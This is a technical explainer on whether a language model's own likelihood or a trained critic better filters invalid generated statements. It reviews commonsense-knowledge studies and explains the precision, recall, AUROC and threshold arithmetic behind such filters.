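# How well a language model's own likelihood and trained critics detect invalid generated statements

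## What are a model's likelihood and a trained critic, and how is a filter measured?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text is usually fluent, but some of it is wrong. Anyone who wants to use this text in bulk, for example to fill a database with facts, can add a filter that scores each finished statement, keeps the ones that score well and discards the rest.

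A language model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to a statement it writes. This could be used as a score that takes almost no extra computation, with a high probability treated as a possible sign of truth. A trained critic is a second model fitted to examples that a judge has marked as valid or invalid. Both give one number per statement, so researchers can compare them on the same output.

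### From token probabilities to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At every position the model computes a raw number for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. To write, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text then follows from the ordinary rules of probability, as Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook, set out. It is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

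P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This product is the likelihood. If the text answers a question, the product includes only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but these are still conditioned on the question. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure for computing the log-likelihood, which joins the question and answer, runs the model once on the combined text, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. A model can also score text that it did not generate.

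If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens of an answer, the answer's likelihood is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. For a page of text, this product would be too small to handle, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which in this example is −ln 0.01 = 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A lower NLL means a more probable text.

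Each additional token multiplies the likelihood by at most one, so long texts get low likelihoods simply because they are long. Zhang and colleagues point out that *War and Peace* will inevitably get a much smaller likelihood than *The Little Prince*. The usual remedy is to divide the NLL by the number of tokens. In the example, this token-mean NLL is 4.61 / 3 = 1.54, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 4.64. This means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.64 equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary gets a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size.

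The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose the same answer had a fourth token with probability 0.5. The likelihood falls by half, to 0.005, but the token-mean NLL improves to 1.32 and the perplexity to 3.76. A filter on raw likelihood therefore ranks the shorter answer higher, while a filter on perplexity ranks the longer one higher. Token-mean NLL and perplexity always rank answers the same way because one rises with the other (2 nats correspond to a perplexity of about 7.4), so a filter may use either. Some papers, including *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025), use "NLL" for the mean, so readers have to check which quantity a paper reports. Perplexities from different models are also hard to compare, since each model may split the same text into different tokens.

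These formulas measure how well the model predicted a statement's wording, not whether the statement is true. Whether the two are related is an empirical question. *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2021) reports perplexities from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. As a filter would require, the true claim that washing hands prevents the spread of diseases has a lower perplexity (97) than the false claim that it helps the spread (201). But a true sentence about Beyoncé's fame scores 23, so the two true sentences differ by a factor of about four, while the true and false claims about hand-washing differ by a factor of about two. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often true statements get lower perplexity than false ones.

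### What a trained critic is

A critic is a classifier. To train one, researchers collect a sample of a model's outputs, have a judge label each one valid or invalid, and adjust the classifier's weights to score valid outputs high and invalid ones low. The trained critic then scores new outputs, commonly between 0 and 1. In work on mathematics and code, researchers usually call it a verifier.

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) built a critic for commonsense statements. They used GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, to write 6.46 million short inferences about everyday events, such as that a person who learns to type fast needed to have taken typing lessons. One human rater judged each of 10,000 randomly chosen inferences. The researchers used 8,000 of these labels for training and split the rest evenly between tuning and testing. The critic was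 RoBERTa-Large, a far smaller model that reads text but does not write it. It worked best when they first trained it on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other.

West and colleagues describe the combination of writer and critic as a product:

P(x) ∝ P_L(x) · A(x)

P_L is GPT-3's distribution over statements, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts statement x and 0 otherwise. Multiplying P_L by A(x) removes the rejected statements and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. This kind of critic cannot correct an invalid statement or add a valid one that GPT-3 never generates.

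The quality of the labels also limits a critic. When West and colleagues later had three raters judge each statement in an evaluation, the raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 (this statistic corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). A critic trained on such judgements predicts whether a rater would accept a statement, and raters make mistakes.

### What each filter costs

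The likelihood filter needs token probabilities, which are hard to get for many commercial models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes the usual interface to a proprietary model as returning text, sometimes log-probabilities, and never the model's internal activations. Whether log-probabilities are available depends on the supplier and the settings. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a contributor quotes a GPT-5 series error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them with reasoning switched off. For Claude, Anthropic's documentation for its OpenAI-compatible interface, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

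An open model can instead score text that a closed model wrote, much as Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 to score claims that people had written. This score is the open model's likelihood, so it doesn't directly measure how uncertain the closed model was.

Ranking outputs by a language model's likelihood requires no labels, but choosing a cutoff requires a few. Lee and colleagues chose theirs using 2, 10 or 50 labelled claims, without changing the model's weights.

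Unlike likelihood, a critic needs only the finished text, so it works with any model interface, but it requires paid labels and a second model run over every output. West and colleagues paid their raters 17 cents for a task of about half a minute, which is cheap compared with paying people to write the statements. Labels that require a doctor or a mathematician would cost more.

### Four things that "valid" can mean

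A statement is valid if the judge in a given study accepts it. The judges differ a good deal, and "valid" can mean any of four properties.

Most readers probably take a valid statement to be one that is true of the world. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) have models answer factual questions without a supporting passage, then try to predict which answers are factual. Nobody can investigate thousands of answers afresh, so researchers normally check them against a list of reference answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare each answer with such a list. A correct answer that the list omits may be counted as wrong.

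West and colleagues' raters judged commonsense plausibility. For example, the statement that someone sings a song unless he can't remember the lyrics is acceptable, but the statement that someone cannot find his shirt and is therefore wearing a shirt is not. Raters can't look up whether such statements are true, because they aren't about a particular person.

Whether a claim is supported depends on the document it is checked against. Lee and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the evidence supplied with it confirms it. They label a claim "unsupported" whether the evidence refutes it or does not address it. By this standard, a true claim is invalid if the document does not mention it, and a claim that repeats an error in the document can be valid.

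Programs are usually judged by tests, which check whether they return the right results on a set of prepared inputs. This is the most objective of the four standards, though a program can still pass if it has a bug that no test triggers. You can't tell from a dataset's name how its answers were judged. *OpenHalDet* includes two well-known collections of programming tasks, but its labels for them come from GPT-4o-mini, like all its other labels, rather than from running the code.

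A detector that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another. Li and colleagues tested SAPLMA, a hidden-state probe (a small trained classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text), on outputs of the open model Qwen3-8B. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 89.8 on calling the right software tool, 65.0 on summaries and 60.1 on code. Perplexity also did best on tool calls, scoring 78.6, compared with 55.3 on summaries and 57.8 on code. Some of this spread may arise because GPT-4o-mini, the judge, could well be worse at recognising faulty code than a faulty tool call. Even so, a detector's score on one kind of validity is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

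### Measuring a filter

Suppose a filter has scored ten statements, seven of them valid, and ranked them from best to worst. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if the filter keeps everything down to that row.

| Rank | Judge's verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valid | 100% | 14% |
| 2 | valid | 100% | 29% |
| 3 | invalid | 67% | 29% |
| 4 | valid | 75% | 43% |
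| 5 | valid | 80% | 57% |
| 6 | valid | 83% | 71% |
| 7 | invalid | 71% | 71% |
| 8 | valid | 75% | 86% |
| 9 | valid | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | invalid | 70% | 100% |

The base rate, the fraction of statements that are valid before filtering, is 70%. The filter keeps every statement whose score is at or above a threshold chosen by the user. If the threshold is set at the fifth statement's score, the filter keeps five of the ten statements, a retained share of 50%. Four of those five are valid, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. Recall, the fraction of all valid statements that the filter keeps, is 4/7, or 57%. Recall always equals precision times retained share divided by base rate. Filtering raises the share of valid statements by ten percentage points but discards three valid statements.

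Precision and recall describe a filter at one threshold. Researchers use two summary figures to compare whole rankings. One is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly drawn valid statement scores above a randomly drawn invalid one. Seven valid and three invalid statements form 21 such pairs. If the invalid statements are at ranks 3, 7 and 10, then two, five and seven valid statements rank above them, so the AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 whatever the base rate. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

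Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where a valid statement appears. In the table these are 100, 100, 75, 80, 83, 75 and 78%, which average 84%, or 0.84. A random ranking would score about the base rate, 0.70, so an average precision of 0.84 is not necessarily a better result than an AUROC of 0.67. West and colleagues' critic reached an average precision of 94.0 (out of 100) on its test statements, where a random predictor got 79.3. Average precisions from studies with different base rates are therefore not directly comparable.

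Precision and recall also depend on which class counts as positive. In work on filtering, and in all the figures above, the positive class is the valid outputs. In work on hallucination (fluent but false or unsupported output), it is usually the invalid ones. Li and colleagues use the latter convention in *OpenHalDet*, so a high score means a high risk of error. They exclude answers that amount to "I don't know" from the calculation.

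Under the hallucination convention, the same ranking and cutoff from the table give quite different numbers. The detector now flags the bottom five statements, two of which are invalid, so its precision is 40% and its recall is 67%. Average precision drops from 0.84 to 0.625, while a random ranking would score about 0.30. AUROC stays at 0.67 because reversing both the classes and the scores leaves the outcome of every pair unchanged. It is the only one of these measures that a reader can compare across the two literatures without first checking the convention. The convention is worth checking in each paper, since the hallucination detector of Goldshtein and colleagues, for example, outputs the probability that an answer is factual.

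## Which filters better when both score the same generated statements?

In the experiment that raised this question, West and colleagues' trained critic clearly beat GPT-3's own likelihood. Later tests on commonsense statements mostly gave the same result when the critic judged the kind of statement it was trained on. A narrowly trained critic can do worse than perplexity on unfamiliar statements. Since the arrival of large models, a third option is to ask a model directly whether a statement is correct.

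### The original comparison

To generate their statements, West and colleagues first showed the largest GPT-3 model ten example events at a time and had it write 165,000 new ones, such as "X learns to type fast". They then had a smaller GPT-3 model write ten inferences for each event under each of seven relations. The relations cover X's needs, intentions, wants, feelings and apparent character, the event's effects, and whatever might hinder it. Removing duplicates and fragments from the roughly 11.5 million inferences left the 6.46 million statements, each a triple of event, relation and inference.

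Crowd workers rated each triple as true always or often, true sometimes or probably, far-fetched or never true, invalid, or too unfamiliar to judge. Triples with either of the first two ratings counted as valid. For training the critic, all others counted as invalid, including those a worker found too unfamiliar to judge.

To build the critic, the researchers replaced "X" and "Y" with random first names, added a small network to the MNLI-trained RoBERTa-Large to turn its internal summary of the text into a score, and trained all the weights on the labels. They compared the critic with two filters that ranked triples by GPT-3's negative log-likelihood (NLL) for the generated text, one using the NLL itself and the other using its mean per token.

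West and colleagues plotted precision against recall for each filter on the 1,000 labelled triples set aside for tuning. The critic did better than both likelihood filters at every level of precision and recall, and the researchers call the likelihood filters "much worse". They show this result only as curves, without an exact figure for the gap. They chose the critic's settings on these same triples, which gives it a small advantage, but its performance held up on the untouched test triples.

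### What the critic learned

To find out which mistakes the critic catches, West and colleagues hid parts of each triple from it and measured average precision again.

| What the score is based on | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 79.3 |
| Inference only | 81.9 |
| Event only | 86.2 |
| Event and inference, scored separately and combined | 87.1 |
| Event and inference read together (full critic) | 94.0 |

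Scoring the parts of a triple separately is enough to catch awkward phrasing, where one part makes little sense by itself. West and colleagues give the example of the event "PersonX has a fire in the bath", which makes any triple built on it invalid. Catching a logical mismatch requires a critic that scores the event and inference together. For example, "X cannot find his shirt" is a good event and "X is wearing a shirt" is a good inference, but the second can't be a result of the first.

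The full critic gains 14.7 points over a random order. Scoring the parts separately accounts for 7.8 of those points, and scoring them together adds the other 6.9. So roughly half of the critic's gain comes from detecting parts that are odd on their own, which one might expect likelihood to do fairly well.

The likelihood baseline may not have been able to detect bad events. West and colleagues describe it as the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the generation, which could include the event or cover only the inference. If it covers only the inference, it does not penalise a strange event. For example, "X calls for help" is a probable continuation after a fire in the bath, even though the fire itself is strange. The event-only critic's 86.2 suggests that many of the invalid triples had a bad event.

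Critics can also rely too heavily on surface cues. In *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that existing critics learn accidental links between certain words and the labels, and so reject a sentence such as "Mr. July ordered wires for dinner at a Chinese restaurant" for the wrong reason. To correct this, they train on near-copies of each statement with one important word changed, for example "run" in place of "swim". They report a 3.07% improvement over the best earlier methods across nine datasets. This modest gain suggests that surface cues account for only part of these critics' errors.

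### Was the contest fair to likelihood?

The likelihood filters had several handicaps that a user could partly remove. One is that they ranked all seven relations together. Inferences about how X feels average 1.8 words, while inferences about what might hinder an event average 7.5. The feelings are also very repetitive, with about 2,000 distinct ones across a million triples. Raw NLL will therefore tend to rank "X feels lonely" above a seven-word obstacle, regardless of which is valid. Token-mean NLL removes the effect of length, but common answers are still easier to predict. Ranking each relation separately would be an easy improvement, but West and colleagues do not report trying it.

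The sampling method may also have made likelihood a less effective filter. GPT-3 used nucleus sampling, which at each step draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This had already excluded the least probable wordings, which are the kind a likelihood filter removes.

The critic had advantages beyond its 8,000 labels. Its test triples came from the same generator, prompts and pool of raters as its training triples, so the experiment shows only how well it works on data like its training data. MNLI provided further human supervision that was especially relevant, since its labels include contradiction between two sentences and the missing shirt is close to a contradiction.

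The raters agreed only moderately, and random mistakes in their labels lower the measured performance of every filter. But raters also share habits, such as rejecting a true statement because its grammar is clumsy. A critic trained on their labels can learn these habits and score higher as a result, while GPT-3's likelihood doesn't depend on the labels. Some of the critic's lead could therefore come from predicting the raters better rather than from better recognising which statements make sense, though this is unlikely to explain a lead at every level of recall.

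### Likelihood with a frequency correction

West and colleagues took the idea for their likelihood baselines from *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models* (Feldman, Davison and Rush, 2019), but left out that paper's main device, a frequency correction that subtracts an estimate of how common the wording is anyway. They therefore compared the critic only with uncorrected likelihood.

It is uncertain how the corrected form would have done, because Feldman and colleagues got opposite results on two tasks. Their likelihood scores came from BERT-large, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. One task was to separate 1,200 valid triples, which volunteers had written for the ConceptNet database, from 1,200 invalid ones that researchers had made by swapping in a random element. Corrected likelihood reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 78.8,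 while three classifiers trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples reached 79.4, 89.0 and 89.2.

The other task used triples that an automatic pattern-matcher extracted from Wikipedia. Each method scored the candidates, and two people rated the 100 it ranked highest, from 0 for nonsense to 4 for generally true. The mean rating was higher for corrected likelihood, at 3.00, than for the trained classifiers, at 2.50 to 2.61. Feldman and colleagues argue that the classifiers' lead on ConceptNet is partly an artefact, because earlier work found that many ConceptNet test triples rephrase training triples.

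The Wikipedia score of 3.00 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the weight of the correction by comparing the quality of the top 100 under ten settings. The chosen setting gave likelihood four times the weight of the correction, and they report no score for likelihood alone, so we can't tell how much the correction contributed. The two raters also agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.23. Still, the lead of about 0.4 points on a five-level scale is several times the standard error, and is early evidence that a classifier's advantage can disappear on a new source.

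The same study shows how much likelihood depends on wording. Turning the same triples into sentences by simply joining their parts ("ferret at location pet store") lowered F1 on ConceptNet from 78.8 to 68.8.

### A second test on generated statements

Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *I2D2*, came closest to repeating the original comparison. They studied generics, general statements about everyday things, such as "birds can fly". GPT-2 XL wrote the statements under rules that kept them short. The critic was again RoBERTa-Large, this time trained on about 12,000 labelled statements. To test the systems, the researchers sampled four statements from each system for each of 300 new concepts. Three crowd workers then judged whether each statement was generally true.

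Ranking by the critic's scores gave an average precision of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for ranking by the perplexity of an instruction-tuned GPT-3. Ranking by GPT-2 XL's perplexity did worst. Bhagavatula and colleagues conclude that perplexity alone is a poor indicator of whether a generic is valid.

The paper does not make clear whether the critic and GPT-3 ranked one shared set of statements or each ranked its own output, and this affects how to interpret GPT-3's average precision of 0.82. A random ranking's expected average precision is the share of statements that are valid. About 82% of GPT-3's own generics were valid, so a score of 0.82 on those statements would mean that perplexity ranked them no better than chance. In a shared set, the valid share would be lower, perhaps 0.7, because only about 62% of even the best GPT-2 XL output was valid before filtering. Perplexity would then have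 helped somewhat. The critic scores higher in either case, but the ten-point gap compares the filters directly only if both ranked the same statements.

### Critics on unfamiliar statements

In *VERA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to build a critic for commonsense statements of every kind. They trained the critic, Vera, from a 5-billion-parameter language model on about 7 million statements. Most come from two databases of everyday knowledge, where the researchers made false statements by swapping in a random subject. The rest come from 19 collections of questions, which they turned into valid statements by adding the right answer and invalid ones by adding a wrong answer.

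Vera's baselines included the two earlier critics and the perplexity of GPT-3.5. On 16 multiple-choice datasets, each method scored every option as a statement and picked the one with the best score. The average accuracies are below, with the accuracy of guessing calculated from the number of options in each dataset.

| Method | Training as a critic | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 33 |
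| Critic of West and colleagues | 8,000 GPT-3 triples | 36.0 |
| Critic of Bhagavatula and colleagues | 12,000 generics | 55.8 |
| GPT-3.5, perplexity | none | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5, asked yes or no | none | 76.3 |
| Vera | 7 million varied statements | 86.6 |

West and colleagues' critic, which had beaten likelihood at every level of recall, is barely better than guessing here. Perplexity beats it on all 16 datasets and beats the generics critic on 14. Much of this must come from the change of material, since West and colleagues' critic was trained on short triples about what people do and feel, and these datasets contain school science and physical puzzles. Size also matters, since GPT-3.5 has roughly 500 times as many parameters as either critic and was trained on far more text about science.

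Vera beats perplexity on all 16 datasets, though it had trained on other questions from each of them. The margin varies widely. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Vera scores 88.8 and perplexity 86.8. On Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, Vera scores 80.1 and perplexity 51.2. A likely reason is that textbook facts appear in print in much the same words as the right answer, while people rarely write down the obvious reaction to an everyday event.

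Multiple choice is also an easier test for perplexity than filtering is. The options for one question share most of their wording, so differences in topic and style largely cancel out. A filter has to apply a single threshold to statements about unrelated subjects, so those differences still affect their perplexity.

Liu and colleagues also tested Vera as a filter on model-generated statements. It ranked West and colleagues' triples better than the original critic did, and it beat the generics critic on that critic's own collection by 2 points of AUROC. Vera's training data included labelled examples from both collections. On a third collection, from a model whose output was not in that training data, Vera only roughly matched GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model, when the researchers asked those models to judge the statements. Training on a large and varied set thus overcame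 most of the earlier critics' narrowness, but Vera lost its lead over general models when the generator was new.

Liu and colleagues also used Vera to filter background facts that GPT-3 wrote to help a smaller model answer questions. The unfiltered facts raised the smaller model's accuracy from 60.5% to 67.4%, and discarding those that Vera scored below 0.5 raised it to 70.7%. Vera still made some strange mistakes, such as scoring the claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse by one day at 0.86.

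*NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses an even larger critic, with 11 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 labels that each came from a single rater. The labels were noisy, with a kappa of only 0.32 on a check sample of 200 statements rated by three people each, but the critic still averaged 77.5% over nine multiple-choice datasets. Three general models of similar size, which picked the option with the lowest NLL, averaged 68 to 69%, even though they were given all the options at once and the critic judged each one separately.

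On five of the nine datasets, however, at least one model that ranked the options by likelihood beat the critic, though on four of them by less than three points. The gap was widest on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a scene. The critic scored 74.4, while LLaMA-7B, a smaller language model with no critic training, scored 76.1, and PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 83.4. This would be expected, because language models are trained to predict continuations.

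### Asking a model for a verdict

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in two ways as a baseline for Vera. One used the perplexity of the statement. The other asked the model whether the statement was correct according to commonsense knowledge and compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Both methods use the model's predictions, but the second scores the verdict rather than the statement's wording, so unusual phrasing need not make "Yes" less probable. Asking for a verdict raised average accuracy from 66.0% to 76.3% and did better on 14 of the 16 datasets.

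Flan-T5 shows a similar gap across two papers. Seven datasets appear both in *NovaCOMET*, where Flan-T5 picked the option with the lowest NLL, and in Liu and colleagues' results, where it gave yes-or-no verdicts. It averaged 69.4 by NLL and 78.0 by verdict. The setups differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the GPT-3.5 result. Likelihood does better on two of the seven datasets, HellaSwag (73.5 to 64.5) and CommonsenseQA, a set of general commonsense questions (72.8 to 69.2).

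Results are mixed on finer distinctions. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for ranking candidate answers by plausibility, such as the colours a penguin might be. Each ranking was scored on its agreement with human data, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Mistral and Qwen2 are open models with 7 billion parameters.

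| Method | Colours (CoDa) | Colours (ViComTe) | Shapes | Materials | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 58.9 | 45.1 | 30.3 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Mistral, likelihood | 51.3 | 34.3 | 26.7 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| Mistral, asked to rank | 46.6 | 38.6 | 30.5 | 36.3 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2, likelihood | 50.3 | 41.0 | 32.5 | 37.1 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2, asked to rank | 57.4 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 29.3 |

Vera is best on colours, but likelihood beats it on materials, and Mistral's likelihood is slightly ahead on everyday questions. Asking the model directly does much worse than likelihood on everyday questions, though there were only 55 of them. These candidates are not generated statements, and many are plausible to some degree, so the test measures how well a method ranks good answers more than how well it removes bad ones. Cui and colleagues got better results, without extra training, by measuring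 how much adding a detail changes the model's internal representation of a sentence. At least for this kind of task, neither a trained critic nor a direct question is reliably better than likelihood.

Prompted judges have nonetheless become a common filter for generated facts, since they need no training labels. *ThinkEval* (2025) describes a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that screened triples with 88% precision and 86% recall against human verification. The underlying counts are small (71 valid triples kept, 12 lost and 10 invalid ones let through). They omit the invalid triples that the judge correctly removed, so readers can't calculate the base rate or how much the filter improved on it. In *Noise or Nuance* (2025), every filter based on a prompted model raised precision on generated triples but usually lowered recall. Neither study compares its judge with likelihood or a trained critic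 on the same statements.

Without human labels, we also can't check whether the judge's standards match people's. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) used models to simulate groups of raters and compared their judgments of what is common knowledge with those of real people. The best models reached a correlation of 0.41 to 0.43, well below the baseline of 0.60. Those models are now old, and newer ones may match people better.

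Judges built on recent models can still differ on what counts as an error. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) compares three that searched the web for evidence before judging generated triples. Llama-4-Scout labelled 80% of the triples true, Claude Opus 4.7 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84%. But Llama-4-Scout labelled 20% false, while the other two labelled under 2% false and most of the rest plausible. The researchers attribute the difference largely to the searches, since Llama-4-Scout used fixed queries and the others wrote their own. A filter that keeps only triples labelled true would retain a similar share with any of the three judges, though not necessarily the same triples. A filter that discards only triples labelled false would remove a fifth of the output with Llama-4-Scout and under 2% with either of the others.

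## How do precision and recall change with the share of output kept?

A stricter threshold usually raises precision but can never raise recall. The amount of recall lost for each gain in precision depends on the base rate and on how well the critic separates valid statements from invalid ones.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Let b be the base rate. Let t be the true-positive rate, the fraction of valid statements that the filter keeps, and f the false-positive rate, the fraction of invalid statements that it keeps. Then:

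retained share = bt + (1 − b)f

precision = bt / retained share

recall = t = retained share × precision / b

In the first line, bt is the number of valid statements kept and (1 − b)f is the number of invalid statements kept. The third line, already used in the ten-statement example, gives recall when a paper reports only a dataset's size and precision before and after filtering.

Dividing the surviving valid statements by the surviving invalid ones gives another form:

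precision / (1 − precision) = b / (1 − b) × t / f

If a filter keeps a share t of the valid statements and a share f of the invalid ones, the odds that a kept statement is valid are t/f times the odds before filtering. A filter that discards at random has t equal to f, so precision stays at the base rate however much it discards.

The share of output kept also limits recall. If 80% of the output is valid and the filter keeps 40%, even a filter that makes no mistakes cannot exceed 50% recall, because the kept set can contain only half of the valid statements.

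### What each cut of the corpus cost

West and colleagues published the size and precision of their GPT-3 corpus at four thresholds. A triple counts as valid here if most of its three crowd raters accepted it. The last three columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded sizes.

| Triples kept | Retained share | Precision | Recall | Highest possible recall | Valid share of the batch just discarded |
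|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5M | 100% | 78.5% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 5.1M | 78% | 88.4% | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| 4.4M | 68% | 91.5% | 79% | 86% | 69% |
| 3.0M | 46% | 95.3% | 56% | 59% | 83% |
| 2.5M | 38% | 96.4% | 47% | 49% | 90% |

For the bottom row, 96.4% of 2.5 million is 2.41 million valid triples. The full corpus held about 5.10 million, so recall is 47%.

At the mildest threshold, the critic discarded 12% of the valid triples, while a perfect filter could have kept almost all of them. At the two strictest thresholds, the critic's recall is within three percentage points of the highest possible when keeping so few triples, so a better critic could have recovered very little of the lost recall.

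The last column matters most for choosing a threshold. Most of the first 1.4 million discarded triples were invalid. The final cut removed another 0.5 million triples and raised precision by 1.1 points, but about 90% of the triples it removed were valid. That share is higher than the 86.8% that raters accepted in the human-written collection to which West and colleagues compare their corpus. Rounding hardly affects the 90% estimate, since the share would be 88 to 91% if the final cut removed anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 million triples.

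Whether such a cut is worthwhile depends on how much harm errors do. If each valid statement is worth v to the user and each invalid one does harm c, a batch with valid share q is worth keeping when qv > (1 − q)c. The first cut is therefore worthwhile if an invalid triple does at least 0.7 times as much harm as a valid one does good, and the last only if it does about nine times as much. Papers usually report the average precision of the kept set, which is not enough to determine whether a particular cut is worthwhile.

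### Filtering a weak generator harder

A user can also start with a worse generator and discard more. West and colleagues tried this with four sources: the smaller GPT-3 model that wrote their inferences, the open models GPT-J and T5-11B, and the human-written collection. For each source, one rater judged each of 2,000 triples, and they trained a separate critic on 1,400 triples, tuned it on 300 and tested it on 300. The table gives precision (%) when the same share of each source is kept.

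| Source | 100% kept | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 84.0 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J | 71.7 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 90.0 |
| T5-11B | 64.7 | 70.8 | 84.7 | 92.2 | 93.3 |

The sources differ by up to 19 points without filtering, but by at most five when 30% of the output is kept. T5-11B, the worst source without filtering, is nominally the best at 30%. The convergence is clear, but the order at 30% means little because each figure is based on 90 statements and has a standard error of about three points.

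A weaker source must produce more triples to yield the same number at a given precision. T5-11B reaches 89% precision when its critic keeps 40% of the output, and the human-written triples reach the same level at 70%. A million triples at that precision would therefore take 2.5 million from T5-11B or 1.4 million from people. The extra volume may not matter because generated text is so cheap. West and colleagues estimate about $6,000 for their whole GPT-3 corpus and six cents for each human-written triple. Even if the user keeps only 2.5 million of the GPT-3 triples, each costs about a quarter of a cent, before the cost of the critic.

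West and colleagues support using GPT-3 by pointing out that its share of valid statements rises towards 100% under extreme filtering, while the other sources level off near 90%. This is weak evidence because the 10% column is based on 30 statements per source, so the difference between 100% and 90% is three statements. If the two sources were equally good, all three failures would come from the same source about one time in four.

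The levelling off may also come partly from the labels. Three raters judged the same triples in the main evaluation, and their agreement was 90.5%. If single raters reject roughly one good triple in ten, measured precision will level off near 90% however good the triples are. The single ratings also make comparisons between the two evaluations unreliable. Raters accepted 71.7% of T5-11B's triples in the main evaluation and 64.7% here.

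### What happens to variety

A critic might keep only safe, similar statements. West and colleagues checked for this by counting "softly unique" inferences. For each event and relation, they removed inferences that shared too many words and word pairs with others until no close matches were left. This kept about 68% of the full corpus and 80% of the most strictly filtered corpus, so the filtered corpus was proportionally more varied. West and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that GPT-3 may rely on stock sentence patterns when it writes invalid inferences.

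The softly unique share may also have risen simply because fewer inferences were kept. GPT-3 generated ten inferences for each event and relation, and discarding some of them, even at random, can remove near-duplicates of those that remain. Suppose the ten form five near-identical pairs, so the softly unique share is 50%. If a filter keeps four of the ten at random, they will contain 3.3 distinct inferences on average, a share of 83%. West and colleagues do not report a randomly thinned corpus of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the rise the critic caused.

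Variety fell in absolute terms, from 4.38 million softly unique triples to 2.00 million. If the critic rejects every inference for an event, that event also disappears from the corpus, but the softly unique share does not reflect that loss.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the number of distinct valid outputs by the number generated, which avoids both problems. Discarding outputs can never raise this ratio. For the GPT-3 corpus, a rough estimate that assumes softly unique triples are valid as often as the others is that filtering reduces the number of distinct valid triples from about 3.4 million to 1.9 million, a loss of 44%.

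Changing the generator can increase the number of distinct valid outputs. Shypula and colleagues asked models for programs that accept a given kind of input, and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Models tuned on human preferences produced more repetition among their valid programs than models without this tuning, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones.

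### Students trained on the filtered corpus

West and colleagues built their corpus to train a smaller student model. They trained GPT-2 XL on three versions of the corpus, then had raters judge the inferences the model wrote for 1,000 new combinations of event and relation.

| Model | Valid share of its training triples | Its own inferences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, not trained on the corpus | – | 73.3% |
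| Student, human-written triples (0.6M) | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| Student, full corpus (6.5M) | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Student, filtered corpus (4.4M) | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| Student, strictest filter (2.5M) | 96.4% | 87.5% |

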